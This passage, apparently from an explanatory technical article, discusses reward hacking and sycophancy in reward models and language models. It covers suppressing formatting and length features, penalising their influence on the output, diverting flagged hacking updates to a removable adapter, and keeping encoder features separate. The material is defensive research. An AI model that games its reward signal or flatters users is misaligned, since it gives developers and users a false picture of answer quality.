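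Reward models can show the same separation. *SteerRM* (2026) identified features for text formatting in one reward model and suppressed them in five others, which reduced those models' bias towards well-formatted answers. The related models shared these features but differed in how much they contributed to the score. Suppressing the features also made some models worse at easy comparisons, probably because good formatting can be a sign of clarity.

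Several remedies therefore act on the head or the policy and leave the encoder alone. Fel and colleagues penalise the squared influence of an unwanted feature on the output. For the head in the wide example, this adds λη₂² to the loss and gives η₂ = 1/(1 + λ). Any λ above 3 brings η₂ below a quarter, and accuracy then raises predicted reward more per unit of effort than length does. In language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, their method reduced sycophancy without changing the preference data, and a newly fitted probe could still detect the concept. GRAFT, a method from Ward and colleagues, also targets hacking directly. It diverts flagged updates to an adapter that the developer later removes.

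Protecting the encoder may still help, because all these repairs depend on features that remain separate. A developer who learns that raters overvalue length can lower η₂ in the wide network, but in the narrow network joint training blended length with accuracy, and no new head can fully recover accuracy. Blocking the reward's gradient would have kept that repair possible, though someone would still have to notice that length was the problem.
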